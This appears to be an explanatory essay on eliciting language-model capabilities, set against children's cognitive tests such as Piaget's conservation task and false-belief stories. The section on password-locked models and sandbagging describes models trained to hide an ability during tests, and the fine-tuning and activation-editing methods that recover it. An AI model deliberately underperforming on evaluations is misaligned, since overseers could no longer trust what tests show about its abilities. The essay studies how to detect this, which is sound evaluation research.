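In Piaget's number conservation task, the experimenter lays out two matching rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. Children of five and eight usually say yes. The experimenter then spreads out one row and asks again. As Gelman (1978) describes in *Cognitive Development*, eight-year-olds still say the numbers are equal, but younger children now say the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that young children lack a concept of number.

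However, the procedure gives children another reason to change their answer. An adult deliberately rearranges the counters and then repeats a question the children have already answered. The children may assume that the question is now about length, or that their first answer was wrong.

In 1974, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear mess up the row instead, as if by accident. More than half of the children, aged four to six, then answered correctly, according to Simply Psychology's *Conservation In Psychology*. A demonstration for JoVE, a publisher of scientific methods videos, compared the two procedures with 20 children of the same ages, using counters and pieces of string. The children were right 62% of the time when the bear made the change and 12% when the experimenter did.

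The teddy version has its own weakness, because a child who ignored the bear's mischief would also say that the rows were equal. Gelman's "magic" experiments deal with this problem. The experimenter secretly changed a small set of objects and asked children aged two and a half to five what had happened. If the row had become longer or shorter, the children noticed but said that the number was the same, and if an object had disappeared, they said that someone must have taken it. They evidently understood the difference between rearranging objects and removing one, though perhaps only for sets of up to about five.

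Piaget's task therefore underestimated young children, but it still had some value. Simply Psychology describes a 1984 experiment by Samuel and Bryant with 252 children aged five and a half to eight. Most age groups did better when the experimenter asked the question only once, but older children still did better than younger ones.

In one study, first-graders who had failed conservation tasks heard other children disagree about weight and mass. Many then passed, even on questions about number, which the other children had not discussed. Their explanations also differed from those of children who had understood conservation from the start, so they weren't just repeating what they had heard. Gelman concluded that such brief training uncovers an understanding that children already have. OpenAI argued similarly that InstructGPT's fine-tuning was too small to have taught it much, but the evidence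 about children is stronger because it includes transfer to new questions.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists describe the problem with the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a competent student can fail because of nerves. In the conservation task, the child's answer is the performance, and the competence is understanding that moving counters doesn't change how many there are.

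Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models mostly in one direction. They readily doubt that a success reflects competence, but tend to accept a failure as proof that the ability is missing. Elicitation is an attempt to correct that mistake by bringing performance closer to competence.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the format of a test hides ability more in weaker models, as it seems to in younger children. A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding an oddly worded question. They used 13 open base models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, and compared two versions of each test:

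| Ability | Version with higher demands | Version with lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
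| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

For tests scored by accuracy, they measured the "demand gap" as

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the accuracies with lower and higher demands. A model that scores 80% on the easier format and 50% on the harder one has a gap of 1.39. One that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75.

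Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. The effect was statistically significant for digit patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for resisting tempting answers. The Pythia family of models was an exception. Hu and Frank also examined one model at ten points in its training. On both tests they tried, it did well on the easier format earlier than on the harder one. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in a larger model may therefore have been present in a smaller one that failed because the test format was too hard.

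The easier format can also give models too much credit. One problem states that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. On such problems, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they strongly preferred answers that were neither. A test with only those two options would credit the models with avoiding the tempting answer, even though they probably had no tendency to give it.

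Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its prompted answers as its performance. This works well for grammar, where one comparison is enough, but less well for planning, because a model may need to write out intermediate steps to find a plan. The probabilities it assigns to complete plans at the outset can therefore underestimate its planning ability.

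### Instructions and practice

People in experiments usually receive help that researchers don't think of as part of the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case involving sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", in which "are" must agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled the hardest of these sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

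Andrew Lampinen argued that this made the comparison unfair and gave the models a prompt with a few examples. With that prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. The examples may have taught the models something as well as showing them what the task was, but the training people received may have done the same.

The same instructions can also place different demands on people and models. This may have happened in the letter puzzles on which eight-year-olds beat the models. In a related dispute about a scrambled alphabet, Webb and colleagues argued that the models' real difficulty was counting positions in the new order. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at a printed alphabet. A tester could check whether counting is the problem by numbering the symbols for both groups.

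Conditions are easier to match with adults. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a graphical game, and the models played a text version with the same instructions. With extended reasoning, the models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions from what they had seen, but not at choosing what to sample. The conditions still differed in medium, and some models had to answer with a single token, which limited how much they could reason before answering.

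### Models that have read the test

Published tests can make a model look better than it is. In a classic false-belief story, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Children have to say where Maxi will look when he returns. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, where the chocolate really is, while most children of four and a half know that Maxi will look in the cupboard.

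Michal Kosinski gave GPT models stories of this kind and suggested that an understanding of other minds had emerged as a by-product of better language skills. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) summarises the scores as 10% for two early GPT-3 models, 35% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 90% for GPT-4.

In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis objected to reusing the stories from two well-known papers. Scientific articles had cited those papers more than 11,000 times, and at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. Reusing a standard test is good practice with three-year-olds because they haven't read about it, but bad practice with a language model, which may have seen it discussed in its training data.

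They also reported failures on small variants. In a story where someone moved a bookmark instead of a toy, ChatGPT didn't predict that the book's owner would expect to find the bookmark where she had left it. Tomer Ullman found that slight changes to Kosinski's stories could make GPT-3 fail.

These failures show that the success was fragile, but they don't prove that it came only from memory. A variant can add new demands, and we can't estimate a failure rate from a few chosen failures. As with obfuscated planning tasks, it's better to test many systematic changes, including some that reverse the answer. For example, if the cupboard and drawer were made of glass, Maxi could see the chocolate when he returned and would go to the drawer, so the memorised answer, "cupboard", would be wrong.

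The dispute concerned models that are now several generations old, but contamination remains a problem because any published variant can end up in the training data of later models.

### Models that play a child

A prompt can also lead a model to answer as it expects a child would. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 continue conversations between a parent and a child aged one to six. In 1,296 trials, the parent told either the chocolate story or a story about a sweet box that turns out to contain pencils. The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

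- a sentence stating the child's age
- a request for an expert account of how children come to understand other minds, followed by the conversation
- about 100 lines of real conversation with a child of the right age, without stating the age

Both models generally gave more correct answers and used more complex language when the simulated child was older. The real conversations affected the answers even though they didn't state an age, so a childlike style may be enough to change a result.

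But GPT-4 didn't always lower its performance. It often answered the chocolate question correctly even when simulating a one-year-old. In one reply, a simulated baby gave the right answer in baby talk, "Cup-cup! Choco!" The researchers left irrelevant replies out of the accuracy scores, which probably made the youngest simulated children look more capable.

When a prompt leads a language model to answer as a child would, a score that varies with the child's age measures how well the model imitates children. It can't show what age of child matches the model's own ability, because the same model can play both a two-year-old and a six-year-old. Researchers who adapt a puppet-show task for a language model should therefore also ask the question in neutral words.

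### How much experience each has had

A child and a language model can get the same score after very different amounts of experience. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts GPT-3's training data at about 500 billion tokens and gives rough bounds for the amount of language that people encounter. The last column divides GPT-3's figure by the human one.

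| Person | Estimated words encountered | GPT-3 tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little language at home | 6 million | 83,000 |
| Five-year-old, upper estimate | 60 million | 8,300 |
| Twenty-year-old, little language and no boost from reading | 30 million | 17,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 1,250 |

The ratios are slightly too high as comparisons of words, because tokens include punctuation and parts of words. They also leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches apart from language. Frank suggests that this sensory experience helps explain why children need so much less text. Other possible reasons are that evolution has prepared the brain for learning, and that people talk with children about what is happening around them. Part of the apparent difference may come from testing children on simple tasks with plenty of help, and models on harder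 ones.

Data efficiency is how much a learner achieves with a given amount of experience, which is a separate question from what it can do afterwards. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than the human baseline, but only after training on a vast amount of data. Its results show that it can now learn quickly, but they don't show that it could have developed this ability from a child's experience.

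Researchers can study that second question by training models on much less text. The BabyLM challenge limits training sets to 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller limit is within Frank's range for a five-year-old, and the larger one is above it. Training sets this small are also practical to search for published tests, which outsiders can't do with GPT-4's.

In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) tested two such models, both built like GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. GPT-5.2 wrote 11 multiple-choice questions for each of 19 tasks from child psychology, and Dhole checked them. The model trained on 10 million words scored 52.2% and the one trained on 100 million scored 53.6%, a difference of three questions out of 209. Dhole considers text versions of most of these tasks trivial for frontier models.

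Results on individual tasks were erratic. With more training data, accuracy rose from 64% to 100% on physical causes but fell from 82% to 18% on working out causal structure. Ten of the 11 questions for each task were variants of the first, so a preference for certain wording could affect nearly all of them. The smaller model got every question right on the accidental version of number conservation, but any model that tends to answer "the same" could do that. Young children are distinctive in doing much worse when an adult moves the counters, and one score can't show that contrast.

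### What "like a seven-year-old" would mean

Matching the average seven-year-old's score on one test doesn't show that a model is like a seven-year-old in any other way. Two people can each get half the questions right without having a single correct answer in common.

If a model acquired abilities during training in the same order as children do, that would be better evidence of a resemblance than a single matching score. Children typically pass false-belief tests before number conservation tests, and they master conservation of liquid later still. However, a random order of these three tasks would match one time in six, while a random order of six tasks would match one time in 720. Even a match across many tasks might only mean that some tasks are harder for any learner.

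A model and young children can get the same score for different reasons, and comparing their errors can help tell these cases apart. Suppose a model fails half of a set of conservation questions. If it chooses the longer row whenever it fails, it shares a specific mistake with young children. But it could also get that score by always choosing the first option, which is unrelated to the children's mistake.

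Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for developmental alignment, a resemblance between a model's progress during training and children's progress as they grow. They tested ten families of models on number, language, concepts and abstract patterns, using intermediate versions where these were available. They report that alignment was greatest during a certain window of training. Training beyond that window made the models better at predicting text but no more like people, so a finished model may resemble a child less than an earlier version does.

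Shah and colleagues' scores for finished models show why a single match with human behavior proves little. People take longer to compare numbers that are close together, such as 7 and 8, than numbers that are far apart. The researchers looked for an equivalent pattern in the models, in which closer numbers have more similar internal representations. Distance explained 83% of the variation in similarity in a Pythia model with 70 million weights and 85% in one with 12 billion, so the two looked almost equally human on this measure. But on the puzzles about abstract patterns, the smaller model scored 19.4% and the larger one 75.6%.

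Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent at addition even if it uses a different method from people, provided the method works generally. Whether a model makes the same errors as children matters for the claim that it thinks like a child, but not for the claim that it can do what a child can do.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The direct test that nobody has yet published, in which children and frontier models explore the same blicket machine, would have to meet several conditions:

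1. The children and the models should get equivalent instructions, demonstrations, practice and feedback. If the children watch a video of two machines first, the models need the same evidence.
2. The medium should be the same where possible. If the models need a text version, a group of adults should try both versions, to show how much the change of medium affects the results.
3. Each group should have more than one way to show what it has learned, such as naming the blickets and choosing objects that will turn the machine on.
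4. The objects, names and rules should be new, and some problems should have answers that contradict the familiar ones.
5. The main prompt should not describe the model as a child or imitate a conversation with one.
6. The same standard should apply to both groups. Researchers sometimes hold models to an idealised human standard, a bias that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses under the name "anthropofabulation". The comparison should therefore use the scores of actual children, including those who failed, and the same rules for leaving out irrelevant answers.
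7. The results should include each answer and each test of the machine, not just totals. A claim that a model develops like a child also needs results from several ages and several stages of training.
8. Any claim about which group learns more efficiently should take into account what each had experienced before the test.

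## What shows that elicitation succeeded or failed

A few successes in Gelman's magic experiments outweighed many failures on Piaget's number task. A success also counts for more than a failure in tests of language models, so a tester has to ask different questions about each.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

When a model inside a scaffold solves most of a set of planning problems, the result shows that the two together can do the task if three conditions hold. The verifier must accept only valid plans, guessing must be unlikely to succeed so often, and the problems must be too new for the model to have memorised the answers. A tester can check all three. Crediting the model alone also requires that neither the prompt nor the scaffold supplied the solution.

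If the model fails, the tester knows only that the elicitation method didn't work. To conclude that the model lacks the ability, the tester must also assume that the method would have worked if the model had the ability, which is much harder to check.

Gwern's rule that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge depends on this difference. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, a July 2020 discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes the rule as a reminder for GPT-3 users. That month, Sabeti demonstrated the problem in *GPT-3* by running four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, five times each.

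*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact definition. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of problems. It possesses the ability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition too, an untried prompt could show that a model has an ability it seemed to lack.

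Failure can still be evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let $s$ be the chance that the method brings it out if it is there. After a failure, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 50% and a hasty prompt with an $s of 20% fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls only to 44%. If a method with an $s$ of 90% fails, it falls to 9%. Ten failed hasty prompts would be about as informative as one failure of the better method if the failures were independent, but ten rewordings of one prompt will often fail for the same reason. If a prompt, a verifier loop and fine-tuning all fail, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

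A failure is also more informative if the same method works on a slightly easier version of the task. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o solved five-step star graphs without writing out intermediate steps, so it probably didn't fail at six steps because it misunderstood the question.

### Models that hide an ability behind a password

To estimate $s$, a tester needs models that have an ability but don't show it. Few natural examples are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made some, which they call password-locked models:

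1. They trained a capable model to do well at a task and collected its answers.
2. They collected poor answers to the same kind of problem from a much weaker model.
3. They trained the capable model to give the good answers when a password surrounded the problem, and the poor ones when it didn't.
4. They tried to recover the ability without using the password.

The score with the password proves that the model has the ability and sets the target. The score without it is what an unsuspecting tester would see. An elicitation method does well if it raises the second score most of the way to the first.

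The main experiments used models with 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the first three, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so this recovery is clear evidence of elicitation. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a long one and is easier to memorise.

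Training on one category of mathematics problems also unlocked the others, and training on one task could unlock another, sometimes even when the two had different passwords. Training on a kind of problem that had never been locked had little effect.

This pattern can help judge other training studies. Belcamino and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to plan using 40,000 problems, and it still solved none in two unfamiliar domains. If the training had only uncovered a general planning ability, a few examples should have helped a lot, and the improvement should have extended to new domains. The training more likely taught the model ten narrow skills.

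In one of the two situations where recovery was incomplete, the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama but well short of their performance with the password, however many demonstrations were used. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better than every available teacher. It affects planning less, because a classical planner can often supply correct plans.

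The other difficult case was reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on programming and bug explanations but did badly on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never produced an answer worth rewarding. Planners that never write a valid plan also leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

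These password locks are probably easier to undo than natural failures. The model only has to learn one rule, "no password, answer badly", and its good answers came from recent training. Small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover. The high success rate of good demonstrations is therefore a best case.

### What later tests recovered

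*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tried the method on a model ten times larger. One team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, some of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and another team tried to identify those. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability. Prompting was unreliable. Training on other tasks, where the models weren't holding back, didn't work. This agrees with the earlier finding about unlocked problems.

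The same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything. A jump in performance after one demonstration therefore shows that the original test underestimated the model, but not whether the model was hiding anything.

Another approach leaves the weights alone and edits the activity inside the network. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded the average activity of locked models with and without the password. The difference between the averages gives a direction, $v$. They then replaced the activity's position along that direction with the position typical of the unlocked state, $t^*$:

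$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

Here $h$ is the activity before the edit and $h'$ is the activity after it. In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had covered about 61% of the distance between them, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of that distance, which explains why this simpler edit recovered just 26% of the missing performance.

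Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the full edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. Edits in a random direction recovered nothing. The method failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose extra training scrambles their internal activity when the password is absent.

Le and colleagues, however, used the password to record the unlocked state of these models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that a tester who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Its method writes the opening of the answer for the model, which partly restores the ability, and uses the resulting activity as a stand-in for the unlocked state. For a tester without the password, fine-tuning on correct demonstrations still has the better track record.

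### How large the gap is in practice

Nobody knows the best score an ordinary model can reach, so testers can only estimate the elicitation gap from the best score so far. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely cited example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% in the paper's simple scaffold, which offered a command line, Python and a file editor. The best public entry known to use the same model had solved 62.2%.

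The 29-point difference is real, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Leading scaffolds often allowed more computation and contained prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding the bug and writing tests. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones by January 2026. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they forecast 55% and 66%. They suspect that the Cybench gap was smaller because fewer people had tried to raise the score. If so, a small gap may mean that little effort has gone into finding better scaffolds.

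*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more careful comparison on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 139 questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was the ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

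| Model | Level 1 questions, faulty runs excluded | Harder Level 2 questions, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2 questions, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline result is a 28-point gain for Opus, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This leaves out runs that ended in a software fault, and counting them as wrong halves the gain. The fault occurred when a Claude model fetched a web page, so leaving those runs out may also leave out some of the harder questions.

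The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two had almost the same advantage over ReAct for Opus, so the tools may account for much of that advantage. Haiku's results are better evidence that a scaffold's structure matters. On Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% when it had to plan first, clearly worse than with the planner, actor and rater, which used the same tools.

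Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. That held within the Claude family on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The small gaps for GPT-5.5 may be partly noise, because random variation alone can separate the best of three scores from the worst. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, so the gaps could differ in normal use.

Another problem is that published research often tests old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the best model in each of 12,668 papers with the best one available at the time of the test. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For scale, Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about three quarters of that distance. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

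Most papers don't include the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 suitable papers that included a date, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The direction of the result is secure, but its size is uncertain.

They call this lag a "publication elicitation gap", but it is a difference between models rather than between ways of using the same model. The papers also often omit elicitation details. Of the papers on reasoning-capable models whose full text they could read, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general.

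Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests, and they warn that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They also expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear evidence of this. An old finding of failure therefore needs a new test before anyone can call it wrong.

### Dividing credit between the model and the scaffold

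Readers can't tell from a score how much of the work the model did. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding first what is under test. To compare models, a tester has to hold the prompt, memory, tools, grading and computing budget fixed. In a comparison of complete products, each developer may choose all of these except the grading and the resource limits. GPT-6 Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 suits a comparison of models, and its Provider Adapter score is closer to what a comparison of products needs.

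If a provider's content filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, simple scoring will still count it as a failure by the model.

The most direct way to measure the model's contribution is to replace it with another model in the same scaffold. In Starace's plan-first scaffold, GPT-5.5 answered 84.9% of the Level 1 questions and Haiku answered 22.6%, so the scaffold alone can't explain GPT-5.5's score. If Haiku had scored nearly as well, most of the credit would have belonged to the scaffold.

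A tester can go further and replace the model with random proposals. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about pictures. A program then trained the model on each selection, tested it and reported the score. Each agent had ten tries and kept its best result.

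| Choice of training examples | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 28.8 |
| Random choice, average of ten | 31.9 |
| Random choice, best of ten | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, best of ten tries | 32.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, best of ten tries | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

Claude Code gained 4.9 points, but the best of ten random choices in the control gained 3.7, so the agent's choices added about 1.2. Kimi's advantage of 0.3 is smaller than the variation between its sessions. The best-of-ten row is the right comparison because the agent also had ten tries.

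Computation needs the same treatment, since a better score may come from more tries or longer reasoning. Extra computation can't easily explain the structured scaffolds' success on GAIA, because on Level 2 ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while the planner, actor and rater together averaged about 9 calls and 3,100 tokens.

Another approach is to remove parts of the scaffold one at a time. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Lin and colleagues used a program to improve a coding scaffold automatically, starting from only a command line. The improvement came from the scaffold's new tools, its memory and the code that mediates between the model and the tools. The new system prompt (the model's standing instructions) did not help by itself.

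Parts of a prompt can also depend on one another. When GPT-4 played bandit games, a hint, a summary and written reasoning did little separately but worked together. A tester should therefore try each part alone and also try removing it from the full set, because a part that looks useless alone could look essential when removed.

Much of a large scaffold may have no effect on the score. Barbaste and colleagues found that the reported results for mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, are in the same range on SWE-bench Verified as those for scaffolds a thousand times larger. Those results come from different models and dates, so they don't show that scaffolds are unimportant. Much of the extra code handles safety, costs and recovery from errors.

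Finally, the tester should check whether the prompt contains the solution. The stacking method that Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 nearly did, because it explained how to solve every test problem. GPT-4's success showed that it could sometimes follow a method it was given, but not that it could find one itself. A tester who wrote the prompt after looking at the test problems should also try it on new ones.

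Intermediate cases are harder to judge. Kang and colleagues found that offering agents a list of strategies or summaries of research papers hardly changed what they did. When the scaffold required the agents to cite a published method and adapt it at every step, they explored more widely. One agent combined a method that selects difficult examples with a filter for bad ones, and beat strong published methods with a tenth of the data. The papers supplied the ideas and the scaffold required the agent to use them, but the agent chose how to combine them.

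### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 Apple study of reasoning models, reported a failure that needed this kind of checking. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles that could be made larger: the Tower of Hanoi, a river crossing, Blocksworld and a game of jumping checkers. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had a fundamental limit.

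Alex Lawsen replied, in a comment written with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, that parts of the test were impossible. The models had to list every move, and the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 32,767 moves. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves, enough for 12 discs but not for 13. When Lawsen asked instead for a program to produce the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the solution is so well known.

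The river crossing puzzle had a worse fault. Pairs of people had to cross in a small boat, under rules about who could be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the grading still counted every answer as a failure.

These faults don't explain all the results. The failures on the Tower of Hanoi began at eight to ten discs, well within the output limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. When the Apple researchers put the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding it.

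Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then ran modified versions of the two disputed tests. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that output length no longer mattered, and models still had trouble at around eight discs. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The claim of failure therefore held up only for the Tower of Hanoi, and even there it applied to the models of 2025, not to reasoning models in general, as GPT-5's long elevator plan showed soon afterwards.

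### Reading a pattern of results

The same score can have several causes, so the useful question is which further test would separate them.

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What else could explain it | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails when simply asked but succeeds with general advice, such as to check each action | The ability was there and the prompt elicited it | More computation, or a prompt chosen for these problems | Allow equal computation without the advice, and use new problems |
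| The model succeeds only when the prompt explains how to solve that kind of problem | It can follow a method | It learned the method and could apply it more widely | Use larger problems and related ones that need a change to the method |
| The model succeeds in a loop with a verifier | Model and program can do the task together | The verifier picked out lucky guesses | Substitute random proposals or a weaker model, with the same number of tries |
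| One or a few demonstrations produce a large gain that spreads to other problems | Fine-tuning uncovered an existing ability | The model learned only the answer format | Grade the content separately from the format |
| Thousands of examples produce a gain only on the trained kind of problem | Training taught a narrow skill | Poor demonstrations limited what the model showed | Sample the base model many times, and retrain with better demonstrations |
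| The base model matches the trained one at a high pass@k | Training made rare successes more frequent | Lucky guesses | Check every step of the correct answers and compare with chance |
| Scores rise over repeated attempts | The model learned from its results | Luck, or feedback that gave away the answer | Repeat without memory, and then with false feedback |
| One model's score differs widely between scaffolds | A single score understates or misdescribes the model | Different tools, budgets or software faults | Change one component at a time under equal limits |
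| Different methods all fail, though each works on easier versions | The model probably lacks the ability at this level | Output limits, unsolvable items or misread input | Confirm that every item has a solution, raise the limits and test reading separately |
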